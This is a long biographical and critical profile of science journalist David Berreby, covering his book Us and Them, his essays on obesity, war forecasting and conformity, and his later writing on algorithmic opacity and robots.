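# David Berreby: a science journalist's career, from human groups to robots and AI

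## Who is David Berreby, and what has he done as a science journalist?

David Berreby is an American science journalist who has written mostly about human behavior, particularly in groups. His book *Us and Them* (2005) is about why people sort one another into categories. Some years later he began writing about machines. He wrote *National Geographic*'s September 2020 cover story on robots, and his newsletter and podcast, *Robots for the Rest of Us*, covers the machines now appearing in homes and workplaces. In his author's note on the newsletter's entry in the Reletter directory, he describes himself as a writer on how people relate "to one another and to technology."

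### Education and first jobs

David Berreby was born in France in 1958 and has lived most of his life in New York City. He attended an unconventional high school in California and then Yale, where he earned a BA in English in 1981. *David Berreby Biography, Books, and Similar Authors*, a page on the book-club site BookBrowse last updated in November 2017, gives his birthplace and both years. The subject of his degree is less well supported, since it comes from a line in secondary biographical notes. None of these sources mentions formal training in science.

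The same secondary notes are the only evidence for his editing jobs. He worked as an editor for the City University of New York and as associate editor of *The Sciences*, the New York Academy of Sciences' magazine for general readers. Neither job is dated, but the academy closed the magazine in 2001, so he must have left it by then.

He also freelanced, at first for the science monthly *Discover* and then widely. According to Edge's *David Berreby*, an author page on a website where scientists and writers publish short essays, his work has also appeared in *Vogue*, *Slate*, the *New Republic*, the *New Yorker*, the *New York Times Magazine*, *Smithsonian* and the scientific journal *Nature*. Other notes add *Lingua Franca*, a magazine about academic life that closed in 2001. These lists don't show how much he wrote for each publication. The selected work on his own site includes a piece of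 fiction about "ghastly gastronomy" that *Nature* published, but it is unclear whether he also reported for the journal.

### Fellowships, residencies and the Goffman Award

Four honors recur in the biographies, and only two of them have dates.

In 1995 Berreby was a Science Writing Fellow at the Marine Biological Laboratory in Woods Hole, Massachusetts, a research institute whose fellowships bring journalists into the laboratory to see how biologists get their results. He has also been a visiting scholar at the University of Paris and a resident at Yaddo, a retreat for artists and writers in Saratoga Springs, New York. His biographies don't give dates for either stay, and they don't specify which of the thirteen universities that replaced the old University of Paris around 1970 hosted him.

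The last of the four is the Erving Goffman Award for Outstanding Scholarship, which the Media Ecology Association gave him in 2006 for *Us and Them*. The association is a scholarly society that studies how media and communication shape people's lives, and it named the prize after the sociologist known for studying how people present themselves to others face to face. Berreby won this academic prize although he is not an academic. Some later notices date the book to 2008, when the paperback came out with a new subtitle, but the award was for the first edition.

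Big Think's *David Berreby*, the author page on a site where he once kept a blog, and AbeBooks' *David Berreby*, a bookseller's page, carry nearly the same biographical paragraph as Edge. This suggests that all three come from one text, probably supplied by Berreby or his publisher, so they should count as a single source. There is no particular reason to doubt it, but the Paris and Yaddo entries rest on it alone.

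These biographies also don't mention any later grant or fellowship, for his work on technology or for anything else. The AbeBooks version adds *Aeon* and *Nautilus* to the list of outlets. Neither magazine existed before 2012, so somebody revised the paragraph in 2012 or later, yet its list of honors still stopped at 2006. Author blurbs aren't full résumés, so he may have received support that they leave out.

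### Writing about science in general

A good deal of Berreby's magazine work grew out of the book or fed into it. On March 30, 2008, the *New York Times Magazine* published "The Case for Fitting In," his article on conformity, and three days later he was on New York public radio asking what was so wrong with fitting in. *David Berreby*, WNYC's page of his appearances, also lists him returning in March 2018 to discuss a similar topic, what science might do about implicit bias (the tendency to favor one's own group without meaning to).

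Berreby profiled the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, one of two theorists who in 1964 independently proposed the quark, the constituent of protons and neutrons. In *Murray Gell-Mann's Quest*, a note that accompanies the article on his site, Berreby explains how he got from race and national character to Gell-Mann. He wanted to know how people come to know things about "human kinds," his term for any category of people, such as a nation, a race, a profession or the fans of a team. That question, he writes, leads straight to the general one of how anybody comes to know anything. It was pressing for him in particular because he was proposing that science had something new to contribute on prejudice and intolerance, and so owed his readers some account of what scientific knowledge is.

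Gell-Mann suits the question well. Berreby jokingly calls him the quark's co-discoverer, "or co-inventor, if you prefer," because nobody has ever isolated a quark, and physicists at first argued over whether quarks were objects or a convenient piece of mathematics. One can ask the same about a race or a nation. Berreby also remarks dryly in the note that such topics are not popular with magazine editors and that he writes about them when he can. He explains why he wrote the profile, but not what he concluded, and gives neither its outlet nor its date.

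Berreby's essay "The Obesity Era," published in the online magazine *Aeon* in June 2013, found a wider audience, and several popular sites picked it up within days. In it, Berreby asks why people had grown so much heavier over the previous sixty years, and whether the usual answer, that they lack self-control, could be right. He opens with what he calls a moral panic, citing a tweet from that month in which the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller told obese applicants to PhD programs that if they couldn't stop eating carbohydrates, they wouldn't have the willpower to write a dissertation. Berreby adds that governments had stopped presuming that citizens know what they are doing when they pick up a menu.

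He counters this with a finding about animals. Gizmodo's *This is not why you are fat* reproduces the passage, which rests on findings that David B. Allison, a biostatistician then at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, reported with colleagues in 2010. Over two decades or more, marmosets, vervet monkeys and mice gained weight while Americans did. Laboratory mice don't choose what they are fed, so weak will cannot explain their weight gain, and it is reasonable to look for something in the shared environment that affects both mice and people. But parallel trends need not have the same cause, and captive animals may have gained weight because their keepers changed the feed or the cages.

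The essay's other main argument concerns inheritance, and The Dish's *Bound To Obesity* (2013) quotes the core of it. People whose parents or grandparents went hungry are more likely to become obese once food is plentiful, and obese parents pass on metabolic changes that make their children more prone to obesity too. A population that was underfed two generations ago and is overfed today therefore faces both risks. Berreby calls this trap the "metabolic ghetto," a term he takes from the nutrition researcher Jonathan C. K. Wells, and he stresses that making poor people middle-class will not by itself get them out of it.

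His conclusions are mostly negative. Boing Boing's *Obesity isn't solved yet* (2013) summarizes the essay as arguing that diet and exercise explain only part of the change, and that people who claim to have found a single cause have to ignore studies that contradict them. Laws that treat the matter as settled therefore go further than the science supports. This seems fair, but Berreby's evidence weakens the single-cause explanation much more than it establishes any alternative. A legislator could accept his whole argument and still reasonably want to tax soda, since a partial cause may also be worth acting on.

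### Lewis Fry Richardson and the forecasting of war

The most substantial of these general pieces, *Cloudy With a Chance of War*, came a year later, in Nautilus on June 25, 2014. The Independent also ran the text, under the title *Lewis Fry Richardson's weather forecasts changed the world*. The piece is a profile of Lewis Fry Richardson, an English physicist and Quaker who died in 1953. He worked out how to forecast the weather by arithmetic, then spent some twenty years trying to do something similar for war. Berreby asks whether his work on war could ever succeed as his work on weather did.

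He tells the weather story in enough detail for readers to follow the method. Around 1900, the Norwegian meteorologist Vilhelm Bjerknes proposed predicting the future state of the atmosphere by applying the laws of physics to a description of its present state. But the differential equations, which describe continuous change, could not be solved. Richardson replaced them with "finite difference" equations, which use the differences between pressure values at separate places and moments rather than the rate of change at an instant. These equations give only an approximate answer, but they can be solved with ordinary arithmetic.

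Richardson tested this in 1916, working on a bale of hay while serving with a volunteer ambulance crew on the Western Front. He chose May 20, 1910, a day for which Bjerknes had published plentiful data, and divided the air over Central Europe into 25 cells about 125 miles on a side, each with five layers. He put pressure, moisture and temperature in half of the cells and wind in the other half, in a checkerboard pattern, so that he could work out what was missing in one cell from its neighbors. He then spent six weeks calculating the weather for 1 p.m. from the 7 a.m. observations.

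His forecast was badly wrong, showing an extreme rise in pressure over Munich when the barometer there had held steady. He published the failure in full anyway, in 1922, and Berreby plainly admires him for it. Much later, the Irish meteorologist Peter Lynch traced the error to small amounts of noise in the 1910 measurements, so the method itself had been sound. It became the standard way to forecast once computers could do the sums faster than the weather changed, and it still is.

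Berreby is less reliable on turbulence. Richardson devised a ratio, now named after him, that compares the effect of temperature differences between layers of air with the effect of differences in wind speed. Berreby writes in Nautilus that a high value means more and larger eddies. By the usual convention, however, a high positive value means that the air is stably layered, with warmer air above cooler, which damps the eddies. Turbulence tends to set in when the number is low. The slip doesn't harm the story, but readers shouldn't rely on the article for the physics.

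Richardson began his war research with the same refusal to accept that something was random because it looked random. He defined a "deadly quarrel" as any conflict in which one person deliberately caused another's death, and counted them from 1820 onward. He did not judge who was a terrorist and who was a freedom fighter. "Counting is an antiseptic against prejudice," he wrote, which may explain why Berreby, who wrote a book about group loyalties, wanted to write about him. Richardson then ranked each quarrel by the base-10 logarithm of the number of people killed, so a riot that kills 100 people has magnitude 2 and a war that kills 10 million has magnitude 7.

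Plotted that way, the quarrels followed a power law, in which each tenfold rise in deaths cuts the number of conflicts by about the same factor, all the way up the scale. Earthquakes follow a similar pattern. Berreby concludes that giant wars are "roughly predictable" rather than appalling surprises that spring from unique circumstances. He points to later work in which the physicist Neil Johnson, the economist Michael Spagat and their co-authors found a similar pattern in conventional wars, terrorist attacks and cyber-attacks.

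That sentence uses "predictable" loosely. We can use a power law for the size of wars to estimate roughly how often to expect one that kills ten million people, but not which decade it will come in or who will fight it. Insurers have the same kind of knowledge about floods. Richardson's weather equations, by contrast, calculate tomorrow's state from today's. Berreby does call the newer findings a starting point, and he reports that they give some indication of when attacks are most likely. But he closes by urging readers to "check the forecast," and on the evidence in his own article, nobody could yet forecast war the way Richardson's equations forecast weather.

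## What did his book Us and Them argue, and how was it received?

Little, Brown published *Us and Them: Understanding Your Tribal Mind* on October 24, 2005. The University of Chicago Press reissued it in 2008 as *Us and Them: The Science of Identity*. A notice on Cognition and Culture, a site for researchers who study culture and the mind, lists the reissue as a second edition with a new preface. Berreby told BookBrowse that the book's emotional origin was his difficulty dealing with anybody who assumes there is only one way to sort humanity.

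### What a human kind is

Scientists who study people usually focus on either the whole species or the individual. Berreby observes in the first chapter that they are much less comfortable with the categories in between, which people use for most of their everyday thinking about one another. He calls these categories human kinds, a term he takes from the philosopher Ian Hacking and the psychological anthropologist Lawrence Hirschfeld. A human kind is any label that covers more than one person and fewer than all. Basques and plumbers are human kinds, and so are the women who used to share the ladies' room on a morning Staten Island ferry, who told reporters that belonging to that group meant a lot to them.

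Some kinds are mainly categories, which people define by traits, such as white hair for old people. Others are entities made of people, held together by their members' obligations. We talk about an entity as if it were a person. We can say that the navy decided to recruit more sailors, but it would be odd to say that the world's mothers had decided anything.

A kind can change from a category into a group that acts together, or the reverse, without any new facts about what its members have in common. In 1950s North America, Berreby writes, "homosexual" was mostly a category, but by 2005 people spoke of gays and lesbians as a group that wants things, makes decisions and votes. New York's Norwegians, by contrast, once had neighborhoods, clubs and churches that organized their lives, but now, apart from an annual parade, they are mostly people who share an ancestry.

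### Category first, evidence second

Berreby writes in *Berreby's Law*, a short piece for Edge, that "human kinds exist only in human minds." He argues that people resemble and differ from one another in endlessly many ways, so anyone who compares two groups will find some measure on which they differ, even if the groups were picked at random. The differences between two nations, for example, therefore cannot be what led people to sort humanity into nations.

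Berreby's best example is left-handed people. On a question-and-answer page about the book, he points out that they differ biologically from right-handers and that common phrases disparage them, yet they have no flag, political party or dormitories of their own. His claim that thousands of them die every year from using products made for right-handers is much shakier. Children learn which categories matter from the adults around them, and then notice the evidence.

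This shows that a real difference is not enough to make a human kind, but not that differences play no part. Berreby concedes that nobody would believe in a category without some visible difference to support it. He is less convincing when he says that race or nationality makes "no more sense" than the alternatives nobody uses. I can guess your language and passport from your nationality, but almost nothing from the fact that you live at an odd-numbered address.

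Berreby replies that much of this predictive power comes from people acting on the belief. Hacking calls this a "looping effect," and *Us and Them* (Knowlton, 2006), a report on Berreby's November 2005 talk at the New York Academy of Sciences, describes how it works. Somebody thinks of a category and persuades others that it is a good one. The people it covers begin to use it as a guide to how they should behave, and their behavior then becomes evidence that the category is real. For example, "red state" and "blue state" began as colors on an election-night map and came to stand for kinds of voter, with beliefs and habits to match.

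So a human kind can depend entirely on belief and still have real effects. Scientific American Mind's *Putting People into Bins* (2006) quotes Berreby's example of a white person and a black person in New York who agree over coffee that race is all in the mind. When they go outside and hail a taxi, the white person is more likely to get one. "In that moment, race is as real as gravity," he writes, though gravity would continue even if everybody stopped believing in it.

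### The human-kind code

Berreby gives two reasons why football fandom, race and religion feel enough alike that people can discuss them in the same words. First, the mind sorts people with the same general ability it uses to sort birds and breakfast cereals. Second, it has rules reserved for human kinds, which work outside awareness and don't follow ordinary logic. He calls these rules the human-kind code.

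Berreby's neatest evidence is the word "we." In "We Americans number about 290 million," it refers to living people whom a census can count. In "We Americans beat Spain in a war," it includes soldiers who died long ago, though the speaker did none of the fighting. Listeners accept both sentences without noticing that the meaning of "we" has changed, yet "We left-handed folk are a generous people" strikes them as nonsense, so they must be following some rule, though few could state it.

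He also cites an experiment in which Asian American women at Harvard did better on a math test after being reminded that they were Asian than after being reminded that they were women. Psychologists repeated the experiment in 2014 and got mixed results, so it now gives his argument little support.

Berreby compares the code to the capacity for language. All children are born able to learn a language, and where they grow up determines whether it is Hindi or English. In the same way, he suggests, one child learns that race is the great division in life and another learns that it is religion. At the academy he went further and suggested that science might one day find a separate module in the brain for human kinds. That remains a conjecture, because a general-purpose mind could also explain why people everywhere sort one another quickly and without reflection. Berreby himself shows how widely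 general mental habits apply when he notes that people yell at a crashed computer as if it had meant to ruin their work. He returned to that habit when he wrote about robots.

Berreby concludes that people can choose how to use the Us-Them code, even though it is involuntary. "The Us-Them code does not own you," he writes. "You own it." His reason is that everyone belongs to many kinds at once. Charles Johnston, a white American whom Shawnee Indians captured in 1790, befriended a black slave in the camp because they were the only English speakers there. In a New York police station in 1997, a white officer noticed a tiny crucifix around the neck of a black man he had arrested and beaten. The officer told the man that he too believed in Jesus, and apologized. If people can change whom they see as one of their own that fast, Berreby argues, no hatred between two groups is inevitable.

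But the officer saw a fellow Christian because he noticed a crucifix, not because he chose to. Berreby told his audience at the academy that circumstance guides people more than membership does, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that each of us owns the code. Choice more plausibly enters indirectly, when somebody decides which circumstances and symbols to put in front of other people. Berreby played the audience a recording of Robert F. Kennedy telling a mostly African American crowd that Martin Luther King Jr. was dead. Kennedy reminded them that a white man had killed his brother, too, and so made himself and the crowd into one "we." I find that version of the claim convincing, though it gives far more power to politicians than to the ordinary reader Berreby addresses.

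### The contact hypothesis

The book also sharply dismisses the contact hypothesis, the idea that prejudice weakens when members of different groups meet. Opinion Science, a psychology podcast, traces the idea to Harvard psychologist Gordon Allport's book *The Nature of Prejudice*. Henry Gee, an editor at *Nature*, quotes Berreby's view in his Scientific American review, *Tricky, Turbulent, Tribal*. Berreby reports that most scholars now consider the hypothesis a muddle because "actual contact sometimes makes people more prejudiced." His example is the American campus, where an emphasis on diversity has led students to join one group and avoid the others.

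That example doesn't support him. Students who avoid one another have little contact, so their attitudes can't show what contact does. Allport also never claimed that proximity alone was enough. He expected contact to work best when the groups met as equals and cooperated toward a shared goal with an authority's support.

Later research has supported Allport more than Berreby did. In 2006 the psychologists Thomas Pettigrew and Linda Tropp pooled more than 500 studies and found that contact was typically associated with less prejudice. In *Random Roommates, Broader Minds* (2025), Gaither, Naidu and Reilly draw on decades of such work to recommend that colleges assign roommates at random. They conclude that contact reduces prejudice and increases students' sense of belonging, but only when institutions structure it properly. Berreby was right that contact can backfire, but "muddle" was too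 strong a word.

### What the reviewers thought

Gee called *Us and Them* a "brave book," a phrase the University of Chicago Press used in its publicity. Gee wrote his review a few months after British-born suicide bombers had killed more than 50 people in London, and he valued Berreby's account of how quickly neighbors can become enemies. He spends more of the review applying the argument to London than testing it. Richard Lipkin, in Scientific American Mind, also reviewed the book favorably and praised Berreby's thoughtful reflection on how to categorize people responsibly.

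Kirkus Reviews (2005) found *Us and Them* provocative and absorbing but "sometimes meandering." Publishers Weekly made the same complaint much more strongly. Its reviewer admired the research and the conversational style, which made even the neuroscience easy to follow, but thought Berreby rushed from one example to the next without showing where he was going. The reviewer said the book often read like "a collection of anecdotes, musings and insights" and might not break new intellectual ground.

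The first chapter supports part of this. Within a few pages Berreby goes from a massacre at a Rwandan convent to two Washington insiders joking about college football, and then to a lunch at which Winston Churchill mistook Irving Berlin for Isaiah Berlin. But each story illustrates a point, and the points follow in a sensible order. He defines human kinds, shows that people talk about them all in the same way, and infers a shared mental process. However, he spends pages on the examples and only a few sentences on the inference to a special faculty, on which much of the book depends.

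The chapter titles in the Chicago edition of *Us and Them*, such as "Them, We Burn" and "The Heads on the Poles," don't help a lost reader much either. Berreby says he leaves the history of terms like "stereotype" and "prejudice" until chapter 10, and kin selection until chapter 15, the last. Not every reader minded. Jodi Forschmiedt, in a review quoted by the bookseller Powell's, warned that the dense text takes concentration but said that Berreby "takes his time and makes his case."

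The charge that Berreby broke no new ground is fair but not very damaging to a work of science journalism. He openly borrowed his main term and presented the book as one perspective on other people's research. His most original proposal, the dedicated faculty, has the least evidence behind it.

Hirschfeld, whose work had supplied the term, responded to Berreby's talk at the academy. He admired the argument and predicted that the book would have "an extraordinary impact." He was hardly a detached judge, since Little, Brown co-sponsored the event and the academy had once employed Berreby on its magazine. But he added a serious qualification, saying that most group thinking doesn't involve degrading anybody else and that only a few kinds, such as race and gender, are necessarily defined by opposition between an "us" and a "them."

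Berreby and Hirschfeld had differed on this before. *Human Kinds in the Making*, Berreby's review of an earlier book by Hirschfeld, called the book "startling, subtle and challenging" and reported its claim that children have a pervasive tendency to think racially. If Hirschfeld is right, race has a special hold on the mind that sports fandom lacks. Berreby replies on his question-and-answer page that one faculty can produce very different results, as the capacity for language produces both Chinese and English. This answers the moral worry that he equates racism with sports rivalry, but it leaves open whether children learn to divide people by race more readily than in other ways.

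### "The Case for Fitting In"

Berreby wrote about groups again in his 2008 magazine article "The Case for Fitting In." In that article and in *People Are Sheep*, an essay for Edge, he argues that social scientists looked at the obedient crowds of the twentieth century, concluded that most people are cowardly conformists, and misread their own experiments to prove it.

Berreby's main example is a series of experiments that the psychologist Solomon Asch ran in the 1950s. Each volunteer looked at a line and said which of three others matched it in length. The rest of the group were Asch's collaborators, and on 12 occasions they all gave the same wrong answer. Berreby, following a 2006 paper by the psychologists Bert Hodges and Anne Geyer, stresses that the typical volunteer agreed with the group three times and contradicted it nine times, whereas textbooks focus on the volunteers who went along.

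Figures in Harford's *The truth about our norm core* (2015) support Berreby. Only six of the 123 volunteers conformed every time, and more than half answered correctly at least nine times. But Berreby's average of three wrong answers in 12 is a little low, and closer to the median. *Conformity Questions*, an Overcoming Bias blog post replying to the magazine article, puts the share of wrong answers at 32 percent, or nearly four in 12.

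Hodges and Geyer, whose paper is quoted at length in Cognition and Culture's *On conformism among social psychologists*, also explain why a sensible person might sometimes give a wrong answer. They argue that volunteers owed the experimenter the truth but also had reason to take the others seriously and not treat them as fools. By agreeing occasionally, a volunteer could show respect without giving up their own view. Unlike the usual account, theirs predicts that people will agree more often with strangers than with friends, because friends can be blunt with each other.

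Berreby concludes more broadly that people have to trust one another, and that this need explains much of what looks like sheeplike conformity. He says Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which volunteers gave what they believed were severe electric shocks to a stranger, really tested the volunteers' trust in the experimenter. He may be right, but misplaced trust in authority is a large part of what worried people about Milgram's results. Asch's effect was also real, since volunteers who judged the lines without group pressure rarely made mistakes.

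### "The Things That Divide Us"

Ten years later Berreby wrote "The Things That Divide Us" for *National Geographic*'s April 2018 issue on race. The magazine published it online as *Why Do We See So Many Things as 'Us vs. Them'?* (2018). He argues that people favor their own group from infancy, often without knowing it, but can change their minds about who belongs to it.

To test the first half of the claim, Berreby lay in a brain scanner at New York University. The neuroscientist Jay Van Bavel showed him the faces of 12 white and 12 black men, told him whether each was on the Tigers or the Leopards, and assigned him to the Leopards. Regions of his brain associated with liking and with recognizing faces responded more strongly to fellow Leopards of either race. Berreby says that without the teams he would almost certainly have shown an unconscious preference for white faces. Van Bavel's wider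 research makes that plausible, but one man's scan can't establish it.

The second half comes from the Robbers Cave experiment of 1954. Researchers divided 22 similar white boys at an Oklahoma summer camp into two groups, the Rattlers and the Eagles, who were raiding each other's bunkhouses within days of meeting. The researchers then staged problems that neither group could solve alone, such as a broken-down truck, and by the end of camp the boys were singing together. Berreby takes this as proof that tribal feeling awakens easily. He doesn't mention that the lead researcher, Muzafer Sherif, had abandoned a similar camp the year before, when the boys wouldn't turn on each other.

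The most interesting part of the article is his reporting from Benue state in Nigeria, where fighting broke out in 2014 between Tiv farmers in the village of Zongo and Hausa-Fulani herders in nearby Daudu. The aid organization Mercy Corps offered both communities money and materials for wells if they trained in negotiation and then built and ran the wells together. When Berreby visited in October 2017, the two sides were meeting again. The peace was still holding when he finished writing, although violence elsewhere in the region had worsened.

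Mercy Corps had left other villages out of the program so that researchers could compare them, and Berreby noted that the results weren't in yet. Christopher Grady, the political scientist he interviewed about the measurements, published the results with colleagues in 2023. The program, which used the structured, cooperative kind of contact that Allport had recommended, had increased trust and voluntary contact between farmers and herders, even among people who had taken little or no part in it.

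Berreby was equally cautious about training police officers to notice their unconscious biases. He sat in on a workshop in Indianapolis, where the police chief planned to train all 1,600 of his officers with a course by the criminologist Lorie Fridell. Berreby wrote that nobody yet knew whether such courses changed what officers do on the street. When researchers evaluated Fridell's course in the New York City police department in 2020, they found little sign that it had reduced racial disparities in enforcement.

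## How did he come to write about algorithms and robots?

Berreby moved from writing about people to writing about machines by way of personal autonomy, which involves both. In January 2014, he told his blog's readers that he would now write about who makes people's decisions for them. He made no similar announcement when he moved from autonomy to algorithms and robots, but the order of his articles makes that progression fairly clear.

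### From Mind Matters to Other Knows Best

Around 2010 Berreby began writing Mind Matters, a wide-ranging blog about human behavior, for Big Think. The posts Big Think lists from about 2011 and 2012 include one on whether Greeks save less than Germans because they speak Greek, and one on why people underestimate how fattening organic chocolate-covered peanuts are.

A recurring theme was that people don't reason the way economists' models assume. Berreby had already explained why he thought this mattered in *POST-RATIONAL ECONOMIC MAN*, his answer to the website Edge's 2009 question about what would change everything. Elections, jury trials and free markets, he wrote, all rest on an eighteenth-century belief that people can reason their way to conclusions. Yet voters were more likely to support education spending if their polling place was in a school. He expected scientists to converge on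 a better model of decision-making within 10 or 15 years, and thought these institutions would then be in trouble. That period has passed, and scientists haven't agreed on a replacement. Some of his evidence also looks weaker now. For example, he reported that people are more tolerant of a new idea in a tidy room, but psychologists have often failed to reproduce effects of that type.

Berreby told readers of Big Think that by 2014 human irrationality was no longer news, and he was hearing far more about how to use it. Governments were "nudging" citizens, or arranging choices so that people would tend to pick the option officials preferred. Businesses were doing much the same to customers. Berreby argued that both were pursuing old goals by new means. In 1980, safety campaigns, advertisements and tax notices gave people a reason and left them to decide, while the newer techniques work without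 people noticing. Marketers don't need to survey people if cell towers record where they go and Facebook records what they like.

Psychology leads to machines because once psychologists have shown that people's biases are predictable, somebody can exploit those biases or correct for them, and doing that for millions of people at once takes sensors and software. Berreby called the result an "Other Knows Best" world and used the car as its symbol. Cars already reminded drivers to wear seat belts and logged their speed, and he thought they would eventually prevent them from driving at all.

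He put some rather different things under this heading. Someone who buys a gadget to get herself to the gym knows what it is for, while a shopper may not know that anyone is collecting data on her habits from her phone. Only the shopper's case fits his definition of a technique that bypasses the conscious mind. But Berreby did see that people were not simply victims. Verizon was charging parents $5 a month for a full report on their children's calls and texts, and he doubted that many parents would refuse such information.

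His next blog was called Other Knows Best. According to Edge, he used it to write about the shrinking number of choices that people make on their own, and about how this loss will alter our idea of a human being.

In another post for Big Think, probably from later in 2014, Berreby worried that writers like him had helped to cause the problem. If people can't think straight, it seems to follow that they need help, and that help often means handing their choices to software. Starbucks was using algorithms to schedule shifts that a manager used to assign. High school gyms in Dubuque, Iowa, were strapping heart-rate monitors to students to make sure they exercised hard enough.

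Steve Mazie, another Big Think blogger, answered that psychologists had exaggerated human irrationality on the basis of exotic laboratory tricks. Berreby disagreed. He pointed to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can accept the split or reject it, leaving both with nothing. A player who cared only about money would accept any offer, but people in many societies refuse some. This is a weak example of irrationality, though, since someone who dislikes unfairness may have a good reason to refuse.

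His own solution was to defend autonomy without claiming that people choose well. The quality of their decisions is "irrelevant," he wrote, because the process of deciding is what makes somebody a person and a member of a community. He thought that struggling over whether to go to the gym was worthwhile whatever you decided. That argument works for the gym, where the person who decides badly also bears the consequences. It works less well for the coffee shop, because the baristas never wrote their own schedules and the algorithm mostly took autonomy from the manager. The baristas lost a human being to complain to, and Berreby does mention their "sighs and sulks and protests" as part of working with other people.

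### Ravens and robots

Berreby had written about machines at least once before this. The *New York Times Magazine* published his *Deceit of the Raven* on September 4, 2005, seven weeks before *Us and Them* came out. His website carries it under the title "Ravens, Robots and the Nature of Humanness."

Most of the article is about animals. The biologist Thomas Bugnyar hid cheese in film canisters for his ravens to find, and a dominant bird, Munin, kept stealing from the best searcher, Hugin. Hugin began opening empty canisters and pretending to eat, then hurried back to the real food while Munin searched in the wrong place. Berreby took this as evidence that a raven can understand that another raven's knowledge differs from its own.

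He then turned to computers, which he said were also eroding human uniqueness. His examples were the Pentagon's plans for robot soldiers, a Cornell robot that could build robots, and a British program called Sentiment that rated the tone of press clippings with colored faces. He expected that if no checklist could separate humans from everything else, people would sort machines as they had always sorted one another. He predicted that readers would soon be asked to sympathize with "a plucky little robot" on their side and to hate the enemy's monsters.

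Berreby's interest in machines began before the blogs, but it was different in 2005. He was then applying his book's argument to a new set of outsiders, and he wrote only a few sentences about the machines themselves, without asking how they worked.

### "Artificial Intelligence Is Already Weirdly Inhuman"

Nautilus published Berreby's *Artificial Intelligence Is Already Weirdly Inhuman* on July 29, 2015, with a note saying that he was working on a book about the future of personal autonomy. His own list of work doesn't include such a book, but the note suggests that he came to the topic through his interest in autonomy, since someone worried about handing decisions to software would want to know how the software makes them.

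The article is about algorithmic opacity, the difficulty of seeing why a computer system produced a given result. Berreby explains it by comparing two ways to make a program recognize a handwritten "d." A programmer can write rules for what counts as a "d" and, if the program makes a mistake, search them for the faulty one. Or she can use a neural network, a web of simple calculating units arranged in layers. She gives it thousands of scrawls that people have labeled, and the training procedure corrects its errors until it sorts them properly. The network can then label new scrawls, but nobody has written a rule for "d." Berreby likens written rules to a recipe and the neural network to an order in a restaurant, where the customer asks for a grilled cheese and leaves the method to the kitchen.

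The units in the network's middle layers are hard to understand. Researchers could observe the network's inputs and outputs, and they could sometimes tell that certain units responded to, say, the outline of a face, but not what those units contributed to deciding whose face it was. Jeff Clune, then a computer scientist at the University of Wyoming, compared the problem to an economy of six billion people, in which you could know everything about each person and still not know why something had happened.

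Clune also supplied the best examples. He and his colleagues Anh Nguyen and Jason Yosinski had produced images that meant nothing to people but that a successful network classified with at least 99.6 percent confidence. It labeled a pattern of wavy lines a starfish and something like television static a cheetah. Another team altered a photograph of a dog so slightly that people could barely tell, and a network classified the new version as an ostrich.

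More than one program made these mistakes. Dileep George, who had co-founded the AI company Vicarious, pointed an iPhone app at the wavy lines, and it also identified a starfish, even though his photograph had different lighting and angle. Clune was surprised that separately built networks labeled the same kinds of images as school buses, including "many things that no person would say is a school bus."

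Berreby calls this strangeness pareidolia, the psychologists' term for seeing something that isn't there. When a man sees Jesus in his toast, other people understand the mistake because they have the same visual system, but nobody could understand the cheetah in the static that way. Berreby used "inhuman" to mean that the machine's errors are foreign to us. He does not claim that the machine is malicious or conscious.

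One of Berreby's examples doesn't belong with the others. Les Perelman, who had taught writing at MIT, got a perfect score from an automated essay grader for polished nonsense about the cost of college. He had already worked out that the program rewarded long words and elaborate sentences, so its mistake was quite easy to explain.

Berreby concluded that people who can't tell why a machine did something strange can't make sure it won't happen again, which matters a great deal if the machine is driving a school bus. He also concluded, more hopefully, that a network's odd categories might reveal something real. A bee sees patterns in a flower that people can't, and neither view is an illusion. Clune's group had entered some of its less baffling images in a juried show at the University of Wyoming Art Museum without saying how they were made, and won a prize.

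A 2019 experiment at MIT gave the hopeful idea some support. Researchers trained a network entirely on subtly altered images whose labels looked wrong to people, as when a dog is labeled "ostrich." The network then did well on ordinary photographs. It had evidently learned from patterns that people don't notice but that do help distinguish one kind of object from another.

The article's account of the technology is now out of date. Berreby wrote that it was "not yet possible" to understand how a network had arrived at an incomprehensible answer. The best tools he could describe were Google's Deep Dream, which exaggerated whatever a chosen layer had detected, and a program by Clune that showed which units were active. Christopher Olah, one of Deep Dream's three creators, later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, whose researchers in 2025 traced some of the intermediate steps inside a working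 language model. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found that the model formed an internal representation of Texas before answering "Austin." When they replaced that representation with the one for California, the model answered "Sacramento." Their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

On his own site, Berreby calls this one of the first popular-science articles about algorithmic opacity. That is plausible, since a widely cited paper on the topic by the sociologist Jenna Burrell appeared in a journal only the following January. Some academics also read Berreby's article. Hernandez Ramirez (2019) borrowed its phrase "weirdly inhuman" in a conference paper arguing that internet-connected household devices give their owners a false sense of agency. Berreby had been making a similar point on his blog.

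### The robot cover story

The 2015 article opens in a Brooklyn office tower, where Manuela Veloso, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, looks at reflections in the windows opposite and wonders how a robot would work out that the desks in them weren't really there. She also appears in Berreby's *The robot revolution has arrived*, the cover story of *National Geographic*'s September 2020 issue. In Pittsburgh, she holds up her phone and tells him that people are now comfortable carrying machine intelligence in their pockets, and that the next kind will have its own body and move around without them.

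Berreby started work on the story in 2019 and traveled widely for it. On the Colorado prairie he watched a driverless 41-ton excavator, controlled by a 200-pound device on its roof, dig a hole 62 feet across for a wind turbine. In Salinas, California, he met Vidal Pérez, who had cut lettuce with a knife for seven years and now rode on a harvester that cut it with a jet of water. At a temple in Kyoto he listened to Mindar, a metal and silicone figure of the Buddhist deity Kannon that delivers prerecorded sermons and contains no AI. Near Tokyo he tried on a motorized exoskeleton and lifted a 40-pound container of water, and he writes that he felt its weight only at first.

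He mainly found that robots had begun to leave the fenced-off parts of factories and work among people who had never encountered one. They could do a well-defined task more consistently than a person, but they lacked common sense and had clumsy hands. People and robots were therefore adjusting to each other. Built Robotics, which makes the excavator's controller, reprogrammed it to stop bouncing the bucket on the ground, because human operators see that as a sign of a beginner. Taylor Farms was developing a lettuce with a longer stalk that its harvester could cut more easily.

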